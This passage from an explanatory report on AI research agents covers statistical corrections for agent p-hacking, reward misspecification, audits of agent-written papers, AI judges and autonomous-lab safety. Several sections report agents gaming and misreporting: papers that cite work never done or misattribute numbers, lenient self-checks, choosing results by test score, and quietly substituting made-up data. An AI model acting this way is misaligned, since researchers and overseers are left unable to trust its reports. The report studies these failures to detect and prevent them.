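| POPPER's power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER's false-positive rate was close to or below its target on all three benchmarks, and it confirmed about 60% of the true hypotheses. But the guarantee depends heavily on the language model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark was 78%, even with the same formula for combining the evidence.

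In one false positive, POPPER proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2, but the agent that ran it tested whether variants affect the gene's own activity in one type of white blood cell. The resulting p-value was very small but had no bearing on interleukin-2. In an analysis of 128 failed runs, 36% involved a misinterpreted p-value and 17% a test that did not follow from the hypothesis. None showed signs of p-hacking.

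### E-values for many hypotheses

A test that lets an agent stop at any time does not protect it from false discoveries when it switches between hypotheses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) distinguishes looking repeatedly as data accumulate, which e-values allow, from looking in many places, which still needs a correction. If an agent tests 20 false hypotheses separately and reports any that reaches an e-value of 20, its chance of at least one false discovery can be as high as 64%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in POPPER, whose discoveries will all be false if every hypothesis it receives is false.

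The eBH rule controls the false discovery rate using e-values. For *K* hypotheses and a target of *α*, it finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*th-largest e-value is at least *K*/(*αk*), and counts the top *k* hypotheses as discoveries. With ten hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, while five discoveries need at least 20 each. Unlike LORD, the rule works even if the tests are related, which is useful because an agent's hypotheses are often variations on one idea.

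In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. One task was to find when an image generator draws cats of a particular colour more often than expected. Without statistical tests, the agents' false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%. The researchers then let each agent use half of its queries to search, and used the rest for new queries that tested what it had found. This reduced the average false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same total number of queries.

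Some of that loss occurs because eBH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes every threshold stricter than necessary. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number the agent actually tested. To keep the guarantee, one version lets the agent choose what to test next knowing only which broad range each e-value falls in, without seeing the target model's outputs. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods while keeping false discoveries under control.

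### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues let the agent look at all the data and choose any analysis it likes. They correct the p-value afterwards by measuring how much the results influenced the choice. The ratio that revealed p-hacking in the minimum-wage data also supplies the correction. They call it the selection multiplier, λ, and estimate it in five steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value. The researcher keeps the program it wrote.
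2. A script draws random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of 2,000 participants, and runs the saved program on each. It sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the original and those where it is larger.
3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt and no knowledge of the original run, analyses subsamples from each group.
4. Each copy commits to its own analysis. Only then does it see a description of the original and judge whether the two are the same.
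5. The researcher compares how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group, and calculates λ.

The multiplier is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the reported one, divided by the overall probability that it chooses it. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, and *u* is the reported p-value, then

P(p-value ≤ *u*, given that the agent chose the analysis) = *u* × λ

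Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02. Among 10,000 datasets with no effect, the same analysis would give a p-value of 0.02 or less in about 200. Suppose also that the agent would choose this analysis in 30% of those 200 datasets, but in only 10% of all 10,000. It would then report the analysis 1,000 times, and 60 of those reports would have a p-value of 0.02 or less. The corrected p-value is 60/1,000, or 0.06, which is the reported value times a multiplier of 3 (30% divided by 10%).

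With a λ of 1, the p-value would stay at 0.02. If the agent always reported the smallest of 20 independent p-values, λ would be close to 20 for small p-values, nearly the same factor as in a Bonferroni correction.

The correction raised GPT-6-Luna's p-value from 0.012 to 0.030 for its immigration result and from 0.025 to 0.043 for its minimum-wage result. Because λ is an estimate, the team calculates an upper limit for the corrected p-value and rejects the null hypothesis only if that limit is below 0.05. The immigration result passed this stricter test, but the minimum-wage result failed, with a limit of 0.052.

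The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false discoveries from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated employment trials, and from 97% to 5.9% on the altered data from three published experiments.

Part of that success comes from the 19 employment trials, out of 99, in which none of the copies repeated the original analysis. The team couldn't estimate λ in those trials, so it treated the result as not significant. The method needs an analysis that the agent would choose reasonably often, so it is a poor fit for a request like "find me something interesting".

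The correction also makes real effects harder to confirm. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found an effect in 49% of trials, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%. Replaying still kept more real findings than the agents' own corrections did. On 49 datasets with a real effect, the replay correction kept 39 of the findings, and GPT-6.1-Sol's corrections kept 30.

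The method uses a lot of computing. The best results for the employment trials took 640 replays for each reported finding. If each replay cost about $3, the median price of a report in Gao and Xiao's experiment, checking one finding would cost around $2,000.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's code works, the agent describes its analysis accurately, and the test is valid for an analysis fixed in advance. The prompt also can't depend on the data, so the correction doesn't cover a user who reads one answer and then asks for another. Finally, the agent must be about as selective on small subsamples as on the full dataset. It may not be, because an effect that stands out among 2,000 people may be invisible among 200, and the agent might then choose differently. More replays would not fix this, since they only make the estimate for the smaller samples more precise.

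### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their agentic bootstrap can check any reported result, including one from a human team, because it doesn't need the original analyst to repeat the work. For the immigration question, they gave agents supportive, opposed and neutral personas and logged every model the agents fitted. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed an AI review, and their estimated effects form the reference distribution. The procedure cost about $100.

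The *m*-value of a reported result is twice the share of these analyses whose estimates are at least as extreme in the same direction. If 3 of 100 analyses gave an estimate at least as negative as the reported one, the *m*-value would be 0.06. A small *m*-value means few of the agents' analyses gave such a result.

Statistically significant human results were especially likely to be unusual. Of these, 40% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. The choice of analysis also mattered more than the usual margin of error, as the range covering 95% of the agents' estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the typical confidence interval from one analysis.

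An *m*-value does not limit false discoveries, though. A typical result can still reflect selection. GPT-6-Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable *m*-value of 0.23, but the replays showed that the result's significance had influenced the agent's choice. Conversely, an unusual analysis may be the only one that handles the data correctly.

The *m*-value also depends on which analyses the agents try. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding a more extreme persona would change the *m*-value of a published result, even if the result and the data stayed the same. When the reference distribution was rebuilt with a different model, GPT-5.4, the two versions agreed on whether the *m*-value was below or above 0.05 for 93% of the human results. But both versions could be missing the same analyses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that Miao and colleagues gave their agents examples that varied along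 seven predetermined choices. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents more general instructions, about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions didn't fit their predetermined categories, and one such decision changed a conclusion.

### When the data are biased

All of these methods correct for searching, but none of them corrects a systematic error in the data. Sargsyan writes, "No amount of FDR correction can rescue a biased p-value" (FDR is the false discovery rate). Sargsyan was warning about code that had already seen the hidden data, but the point applies equally to a faulty instrument.

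Suppose the chemist's additive does nothing except add 5 points to the detector's reading. A test planned in advance will find the false effect if she uses enough vials, and hidden data from the same detector will confirm it. Under LORD, the false discovery refills the budget and makes the next tests more lenient. With e-values, a batch with 100 vials in each group would typically give a p-value of 0.0004 and an e-value of 25, enough to reject the null hypothesis. A second batch would raise the combined e-value to about 600.

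Replay doesn't protect against this error either. If comparing the two groups is the obvious analysis, the agent will choose it whatever the p-value is, so λ will be 1 and the p-value will stay the same. In the agentic bootstrap, most analyses of the same readings will show the same effect, so the result will look typical. Revealing the error would require a control, which none of these methods can add if the data don't include one.

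## What happens when the objective is badly specified?

An agent that searches for good results needs a score to raise. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a detector reading may stand in for the amount of product, or a finished paper for sound research. The score can leave out something people care about, as Maria's yield score left out the amount of copper and other scores leave out safety. It can also contain errors, and an agent that looks for the highest score will tend to pick candidates whose scores are too high by mistake.

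### Why the winner tends to have a favourable error

Suppose the chemist measures 100 recipes once each. Their true yields average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement has a random error with the same standard deviation. The measured yields then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. The highest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top recipe will measure about 58%. Its true yield will be only about 49%, and the other 9 points come from favourable random error.

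None of the individual measurements is biased. The bias comes from picking the highest one. If the true yields and the errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ, the share of the winner's lead that comes from error is

σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here error accounts for half of the lead. If the true yields varied by only 2 points, it would account for 86%. The problem therefore gets worse as an optimiser narrows its search to a group of similarly good recipes.

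The table shows the effect of widening the search. In the last column, one recipe in 1,000 also has a fault that adds 50 points to its reading, such as making a by-product that the detector registers as the target.

| Recipes tried | Winner's measured yield | Winner's true yield | Winner's true yield if some recipes have the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
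| 10,000 | 67% | 54% | 45% |

With random error alone, a wider search still finds better recipes, though it overestimates their quality by more. But the rare fault makes trying 10,000 recipes no better than trying ten, because about ten of the 10,000 have the fault and the winner is the best of those ten.

Measuring the winning recipe again corrects for random error, but only a different kind of measurement would reveal the by-product. P-hacking involves the same selection among analyses instead of recipes.

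### A target material, as judged by software

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that tries to make inorganic compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe 17 days of its work. For each target, it followed these steps:

1. Models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes.
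2. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction. The pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.
3. Other models compared the pattern with those of known structures and estimated how much of the powder was the target.
4. If no recipe gave more than 50% of the target, another algorithm proposed new recipes until one did or none were left.

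The objective was therefore to produce a pattern that the software would identify as mostly the target. The laboratory had no experimental patterns for its targets, so the software simulated patterns from calculated structures.

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Critics soon challenged both the word "novel" and the analysis. Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* quotes the first draft of their critique, which reported "systematic errors all the way through", in both the calculations and the experiments. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the critique as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

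The main objection is that the calculations don't account for disorder. They give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real powder, two similar metals may share the same positions at random. The powder is then a different material from the predicted one, and chemists may already know it. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

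In *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The correction explains why two sets of figures are in circulation.

| Stage | Targets | Compounds counted as made |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 58 | 41 |
| After removing a compound that was in the training data | 57 | 40 |
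| After excluding four inconclusive results | 57 | 36 |

The current figure is therefore 36 of 57, or 63%, and the title no longer includes the word "novel". A one-sentence summary attached to the corrected paper still gives the old figures.

The re-analysis is good evidence that the software usually recognised its targets, as the paper defines them. It doesn't answer the critics' main objection, because the corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. Both sides could be right, because the A-Lab may have made 36 of its targets by that definition, and chemists may already have known most of those materials. If the aim was to discover new materials, the score also needed a search for known disordered versions and a measurement that could distinguish order from disorder.

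The stopping rule could also have favoured false successes, because a false success would end work on a target, while a false failure would lead to another attempt that could correct the mistake. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about six per target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed attempts, with independent errors, a target that the laboratory could not make would have a 26% chance of at least one false success in six attempts.

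More attempts would not fix the four inconclusive results. In those cases, the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known compounds, so X-ray diffraction alone could not identify what the powder contained.

### Results that surprise the model

Some agents have no target and have to decide what is worth finding. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores a dataset by looking for results that surprise a language model. One agent proposes a hypothesis, others write and run code to test it, and the program measures how far the result changed the model's belief in the hypothesis.

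The program measures the model's belief by prompting it many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. Suppose 6 of 30 answers are "true" beforehand and 28 of 30 are "true" afterwards. The program starts with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so its first estimate is 7/32, or 0.22. It then adds the new answers to the old ones, which gives 35/62, or 0.56. The result counts as surprising because the estimate has crossed 0.5. A tree search then proposes more hypotheses, favouring branches that have produced many surprises but also trying neglected ones.

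On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found surprising results 5% to 29% more often than other search strategies. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering rated hypotheses from four of the datasets, and they were surprised by 67% of the results that counted as surprising because the model's belief had changed. When the search used the model's direct ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness instead, they were surprised by between 11% and 21%. The change in the model's belief is therefore a fairly good stand-in for human surprise.

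Surprise is a poor stand-in for truth, because a coding error can also produce a surprising result. One of the program's example hypotheses is that hurricanes with faster winds cause more property damage. If the code accidentally matched each storm's wind speed with another storm's damage, the relationship would disappear, and the result would score as surprising for a model that had predicted the relationship. It would also surprise an expert who saw only the result, so the 67% figure does not rule out such errors.

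The same formula would be safer if AutoDiscovery applied it before running the experiment. The average of this kind of surprise over the model's predicted results equals expected information gain. But AutoDiscovery scores the result it actually gets, so it rewards a mistaken result that contradicts the model's beliefs.

Agarwal and colleagues had annotators check the code for 175 experiments from one dataset, and the annotators judged that 98% had faithfully implemented their plans. Another agent in the program reviews each experiment and can ask for a revision. However, even if few experiments contain errors, the error rate can be much higher among those with surprising results. Suppose that 10 of 500 experiments contain an error, and that 8 of those 10 give a surprising result. If 10% of the other 490 are surprising, there will be 57 surprising results, and 14% of them will come from experiments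 with errors. The annotators' sample was not limited to surprising results, so it does not show how often those were wrong.

A false surprise can also attract more experiments, because it raises the score of its branch. The program could guard against this by having a second agent redo the analysis from the plan alone whenever a result is surprising. In the example, that would mean repeating 57 analyses instead of 500.

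### A finished paper

An agent whose task is to produce a paper may stop when it has something that looks like one. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the research behind such papers is sound. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own work in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. All the experiments could be done in code.

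Nine agents attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, along with the full list of conditions. It had no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it, for up to five rounds, until it judged its own work complete. An AI judge then applied three tests:

- integrity, meaning that the paper's claims match the code and records
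- completeness, meaning that the agent has supplied everything the task required
- sufficiency, meaning that the work reaches the standard set by the scientist

No paper passed all three tests, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity test. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed it, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete.

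These tests are strict because a paper that fails one item fails the whole test. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity items across its papers. But when Lee and colleagues let a paper fail up to 10% of the items, GPT-6 Astra's passes rose only from 11 to 13, and the six weakest agents still had no passes.

The most common integrity problem, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Numbers in 85 papers contradicted the records, and 68 papers reported work that the agent had not done. Some papers had more than one of these problems.

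The researchers also read the records of 64 attempts and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of methods at two settings, but its launch script included only one. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but took the list of expected runs from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four planned experiments.

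Restarting an agent until it is satisfied favours this kind of error. An agent that wrongly decides its work is incomplete gets another round in which to notice, but if it wrongly decides the work is complete, the mistake goes into the final paper.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that a number that contradicts the records usually has a real source rather than being invented. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers. Of these, 158 had the right source, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 53 were unsupported. For 47 of the 53, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six were not in the files, though an agent could have calculated them without saving them. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that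 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

One paper gave a standard deviation where it should have given an average error. Another credited a new method with the older method's result. A third reported 1.57 as a measure of how much a quantum circuit had grown, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds one step had taken.

The judge's verdicts fit this pattern. Papers failed 52% of the items on whether the code matched the text, but only 1% of the items on whether the agent had typed in results instead of computing them.

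Misattribution can still be serious. If an agent reports the best of several runs as the average, it overstates its result even though the number is real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not report whether the misplaced numbers tended to favour the agents' own methods, so their data don't show how much of the problem comes from selection rather than carelessness.

The distinction affects which checks work. Simply searching the agent's files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around each number with the labels in the files. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers, and accepts the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it accepted, 78 had the right source. But it accepted only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct.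 A number the program can't trace is therefore worth checking further, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

Agents could prevent many of these mistakes by having software copy results directly from the files into the paper, with each value labelled by experiment and run.

### Choosing results by their test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University looked for selection inside two earlier systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning projects from the first idea to the written paper. The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

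In one experiment, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their method. When the instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory mostly chose whichever four datasets were listed first, which was arbitrary but did not favour easy ones.

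Another experiment tested whether the systems cheated by using the test data. The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no method could be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and they did not always mention this in the papers they wrote. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71% when the expected maximum was 70%, because it had used only part of the dataset.

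The clearest case of a badly specified objective was how the systems chose which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five experiments so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. If a system ignored the test scores, the swap would not change its choice. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores even when the other results were weak.

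A test set, like any hidden data, loses its value when a system uses it to choose the method. Suppose 20 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will typically score about 53%, and the best of 100 will typically score about 54%. A paper that reports only the winner will appear to have found a small real effect.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah later said the systems fabricated results, which is stronger wording than the paper uses. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the findings were "worth taking seriously" and that people should oversee every stage. Both systems are now old, but any system that picks its best result by test score will have the same problem, however capable its model.

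An agent could also bias a comparison of two methods by putting less work into one of them. That method could look worse for that reason alone, and readers could not tell this from the test scores.

### Reviewing the records as well as the paper

Readers can't tell from a paper which runs its author left out. Luo and colleagues tested how much access to the logs and code helps by asking a language model to identify flawed projects. Its accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, with the paper alone to 74% with the logs and code as well. They recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research.

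Times Higher Education reports a similar result from a study of 936 AI agents. The agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people, who chose broad themes and left the hypotheses, designs and analyses to the agents. Each agent typically led one study, and most of the studies were about AI. In a blind comparison, the 936 papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour, clarity and reproducibility, but lower on novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human preprints.

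The rigour result may be unreliable. When reviews relied on the text alone, agents overlooked errors in the code and often overstated null results. In the final week, one laboratory set up its own journal, whose reviewers ran the code and data and found flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Language models rated novelty and significance by reading the text. If rigour was rated the same way, the ratings could have missed these flaws too.

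Complete records help only if someone can find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step. Audit agents that take no part in the research can search these records, trace a claim to its source or rerun an analysis.

To test the audit agents, the researchers took 50 claims from a project and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. They measured success by F1, a score that falls when an auditor misses altered claims or flags sound ones. A perfect score is 1. The best auditor scored 0.97 when it had the records and 0.27 when it had only the report.

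The researchers also gave eight people a paper with deliberately inserted errors and an hour to find them. All eight had the paper's code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent. Those four found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. The claim that audit agents help scientists find 14 times as many valid errors comes from this comparison.

The 14-fold figure is very imprecise, because the group without audit agents found only one inserted error. Finding one more would have halved the ratio. The study also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from the effect of the extra records. The study is still reasonable evidence that the combination helps, since 14 of the audit group's 33 reported problems matched an inserted error, against 1 of 21 in the other group.

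An audit agent also found an error that nobody had planted. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data that it was supposed to avoid. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the state saved at the end of the previous round, blocked the download and continued from there. Without saved states, they might have had to start again.

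The inserted errors were all contradictions between the paper and the records, the kind that an audit of records is best able to find. If a detector reads 5 points too high, the logs, code and paper can all agree and still be wrong. Queen and colleagues therefore say that their test measures the ability to find errors in the records, not whether the science is correct.

### The limits of AI judges

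Most of these results rely on AI judges, which make mistakes. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the highest-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again with the same instructions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. The ranking of the groups is therefore more reliable than the count of 114 failures.

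Compared with the other, each judge was most lenient towards a different set of papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient with Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has settled the disputed verdicts by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In a consistency test, GPT-6 Astra gave 87% of the papers the same overall grade in all four attempts. In a separate comparison with the scientists, its verdicts matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its aim, but only 69% of the comments on scientific quality and impact that its checklist covered. The comparison did not separately test its integrity verdicts.

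Judges can also miss problems by checking too little. The official judge had only about 2.4 items per paper for checking whether numbers matched their sources, while the tracing program checked far more.

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity | Integrity items met | Numbers traced by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 14% |
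| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 54% to 67% | 8% to 17% |

The judge scored Claude Opus 5.5 about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the program scored it far lower. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been careless with the rest, or the program may have been worse at matching that agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against the second explanation because the program recognised about half of the correctly sourced numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. But they had deliberately chosen a similar mix of accepted and unaccepted numbers from each paper, which would tend to make those rates similar anyway.

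A language model and a simple program can make up for each other's weaknesses. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged individual numbers, it accepted 95% of the correctly sourced ones, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On a set of numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the model and the program accepted were correct.

Using a judge to filter many attempts brings back the selection problem. Suppose a judge misses 10% of flawed papers, and a user has an agent write 20 flawed papers, planning to submit one that passes. If the judge's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Revising a paper until the judge approves can have the same effect, because the agent may remove the signs of a flaw without removing the flaw. A final audit is more informative if the agent never receives the auditor's verdict during the work and the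 auditor can see every rejected version.

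## What can go wrong when the experiments are physical?

People can usually undo a software mistake by restoring a saved state, as DiscoveryAgent's users did after it downloaded forbidden test data, but they can't undo a laboratory fire that way. The incompatible ingredients in the Gemini 4 and Maria project ruined only a batch of reactions, but some combinations release heat or toxic gas.

Accidents, in which everyone involved wants the experiment to go well, are a separate problem from deliberate misuse. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, which aims to stop people from using biology to cause harm. The two need different safeguards because a laboratory could carry out a malicious request without an accident.

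### How an ordinary experiment becomes dangerous

An optimiser may choose extreme conditions because they score well. If yield has risen with temperature so far, the surrogate model may predict the best yield at the highest temperature the equipment allows. Bayesian optimisation also favours conditions whose results are uncertain, and the risks of untried conditions are usually uncertain too.

A correctly written command can still be dangerous, depending on the state of the lab equipment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". For example, an instruction to move a robot arm into a weighing device is harmless if the device's door is open but causes a collision if it is closed. Checking the code alone wouldn't reveal the danger.

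The software can also be wrong about what is in the vial because of an instrument reading. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps. This produced a useless mixture and nobody was hurt, but the laboratory was handling a substance its records didn't list.

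The objective may also leave out a hazard. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mobile robot may keep working during a fire unless someone shuts it down, and that its lithium battery could make the fire worse. Such a robot would be working as designed, and would carry on because nobody had connected it to the fire alarm.

### What autonomous laboratories have reported

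The most detailed safety notes come from the University of Liverpool laboratory whose mobile robots carry samples between two instruments. The supplementary information for *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* covers almost nine days of experiments. The robots dropped nothing and missed no vials. The only faults were two lost WiFi connections, which researchers fixed remotely in about 10 minutes total.

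Nine days is too short to show that such faults are rare. If serious handling errors happened at random once every three days on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in nine days. The researchers also watched the reactions carefully throughout, and they had tested the robots for six months with no chemicals or only water.

The same notes describe two hazards that the team noticed in advance. The robots' laser scanners detect objects in their path but would probably miss a small vial on the floor, which a robot could crush. The motors the team had added to open and close the synthesis machine's door could seriously injure anyone caught in the doorway.

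*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes accidents at the University of British Columbia's Hein Lab, where robot arms prepare chemical samples. The glass door of a powder-weighing device has broken more than once because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it. One researcher also described driving the arm into nearby equipment. People wrote those programs, but an AI agent that writes code could leave out the same command.

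Smaller faults are routine. During nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and a sleeping graduate student receives an alert, according to Sisson (2026) in the Scientific American article *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. At AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where agents run molecular biology experiments, Turner reports that a few equipment failures needed human help.

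*Safe-SDL* lists more serious types of incident, including reactions that produced more heat than the equipment could handle, robot collisions, and incompatible mixtures caused by misidentified materials. But it gives no dates, places or sources, so the list is weak evidence of how often these incidents happen.

None of these accounts describes an injury or a fire at an autonomous laboratory, and there doesn't seem to be a public report of one anywhere else. This is only mildly reassuring, because there are few such laboratories, many of them have people nearby, and no shared system collects their accidents. *Safe-SDL* proposes a reporting system modelled on aviation's, with anonymous reports so that laboratories can share what went wrong without revealing their research. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) urges the field to prepare for everything from near misses to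 catastrophic failures.

Records for ordinary laboratories are poor too. Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* argues that the data are too thin to understand the hazards in academic laboratories. So even with a complete list of accidents at autonomous laboratories, we would have no good baseline rate to compare them with. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024, but those totals aren't limited to laboratories, so they don't provide that baseline.

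### What language models know about laboratory safety

With so few accidents to study, researchers have used written tests to see whether language models recognise hazards. LabSafety Bench has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory situations, which come with 3,128 open-ended questions about the hazards and the possible consequences of an unsafe action. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on it.

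The models scored much higher when they could choose from a list. GPT-4o (2024) answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) answered 84.49%, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a situation. In a simplified example, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas near stacked cardboard boxes, and the model's list of hazards includes a spill and a blocked exit but not the gas.

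Fifty people, nearly all students with safety training, averaged 65.5% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions, and the best scored 83%. The comparison with people is less informative than it seems because they had to answer from memory, whereas a careful chemist looks up an unfamiliar substance before using it.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) made the test more like a robot's job. They built 164 tasks around images from cameras on a robot's head, body and wrists at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some tasks are harmless, while in others the right response is to stop and alert someone, or to refuse. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, and listed the hazards and wrote a plan in their own words.

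| Who took the test | Year of release | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Not applicable | 92.0% | 87.3 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 73.2% | 41.7 | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | 74.9% | 48.6 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 77.1% | 52.6 | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 50.0% |

The open-ended score averages several measures, some of which penalise a model for warning about too much. GPT-5.2 named 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. A needless warning wastes time but is less serious than a missed hazard, which can injure someone, so the overall score of 53.7 makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The plans are a more direct test, and half of GPT-5.2's plans failed.

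Both papers predate the strongest current models, which would probably score higher because the open-ended score rose by 12 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The multiple-choice score rose by only about 3 points over the same period, so neither kind of test is a good substitute for the other.

A low score on a written test is a good reason not to rely on a model's judgement. A model that can't name the gas hazard when someone describes the scene is unlikely to notice it while busy with a long experiment. A high score is weaker evidence that the model's judgement is reliable. The test includes the relevant facts, but an agent in a laboratory may not know that a door is closed or that a bottle has the wrong label. The questions are also about safety, which prompts the model to think about it. The model's answers don't change the room in either benchmark, so neither can show whether an agent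 notices that its last action went wrong.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Another approach is to build caution into the rule that chooses the experiments. Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a test to the ordinary search. Besides its surrogate for the yield, the software fits one for a quantity that has to stay within a limit, such as the peak temperature. It runs a trial at condition *x* only if

*μ*(*x*) + *kσ*(*x*) ≤ limit

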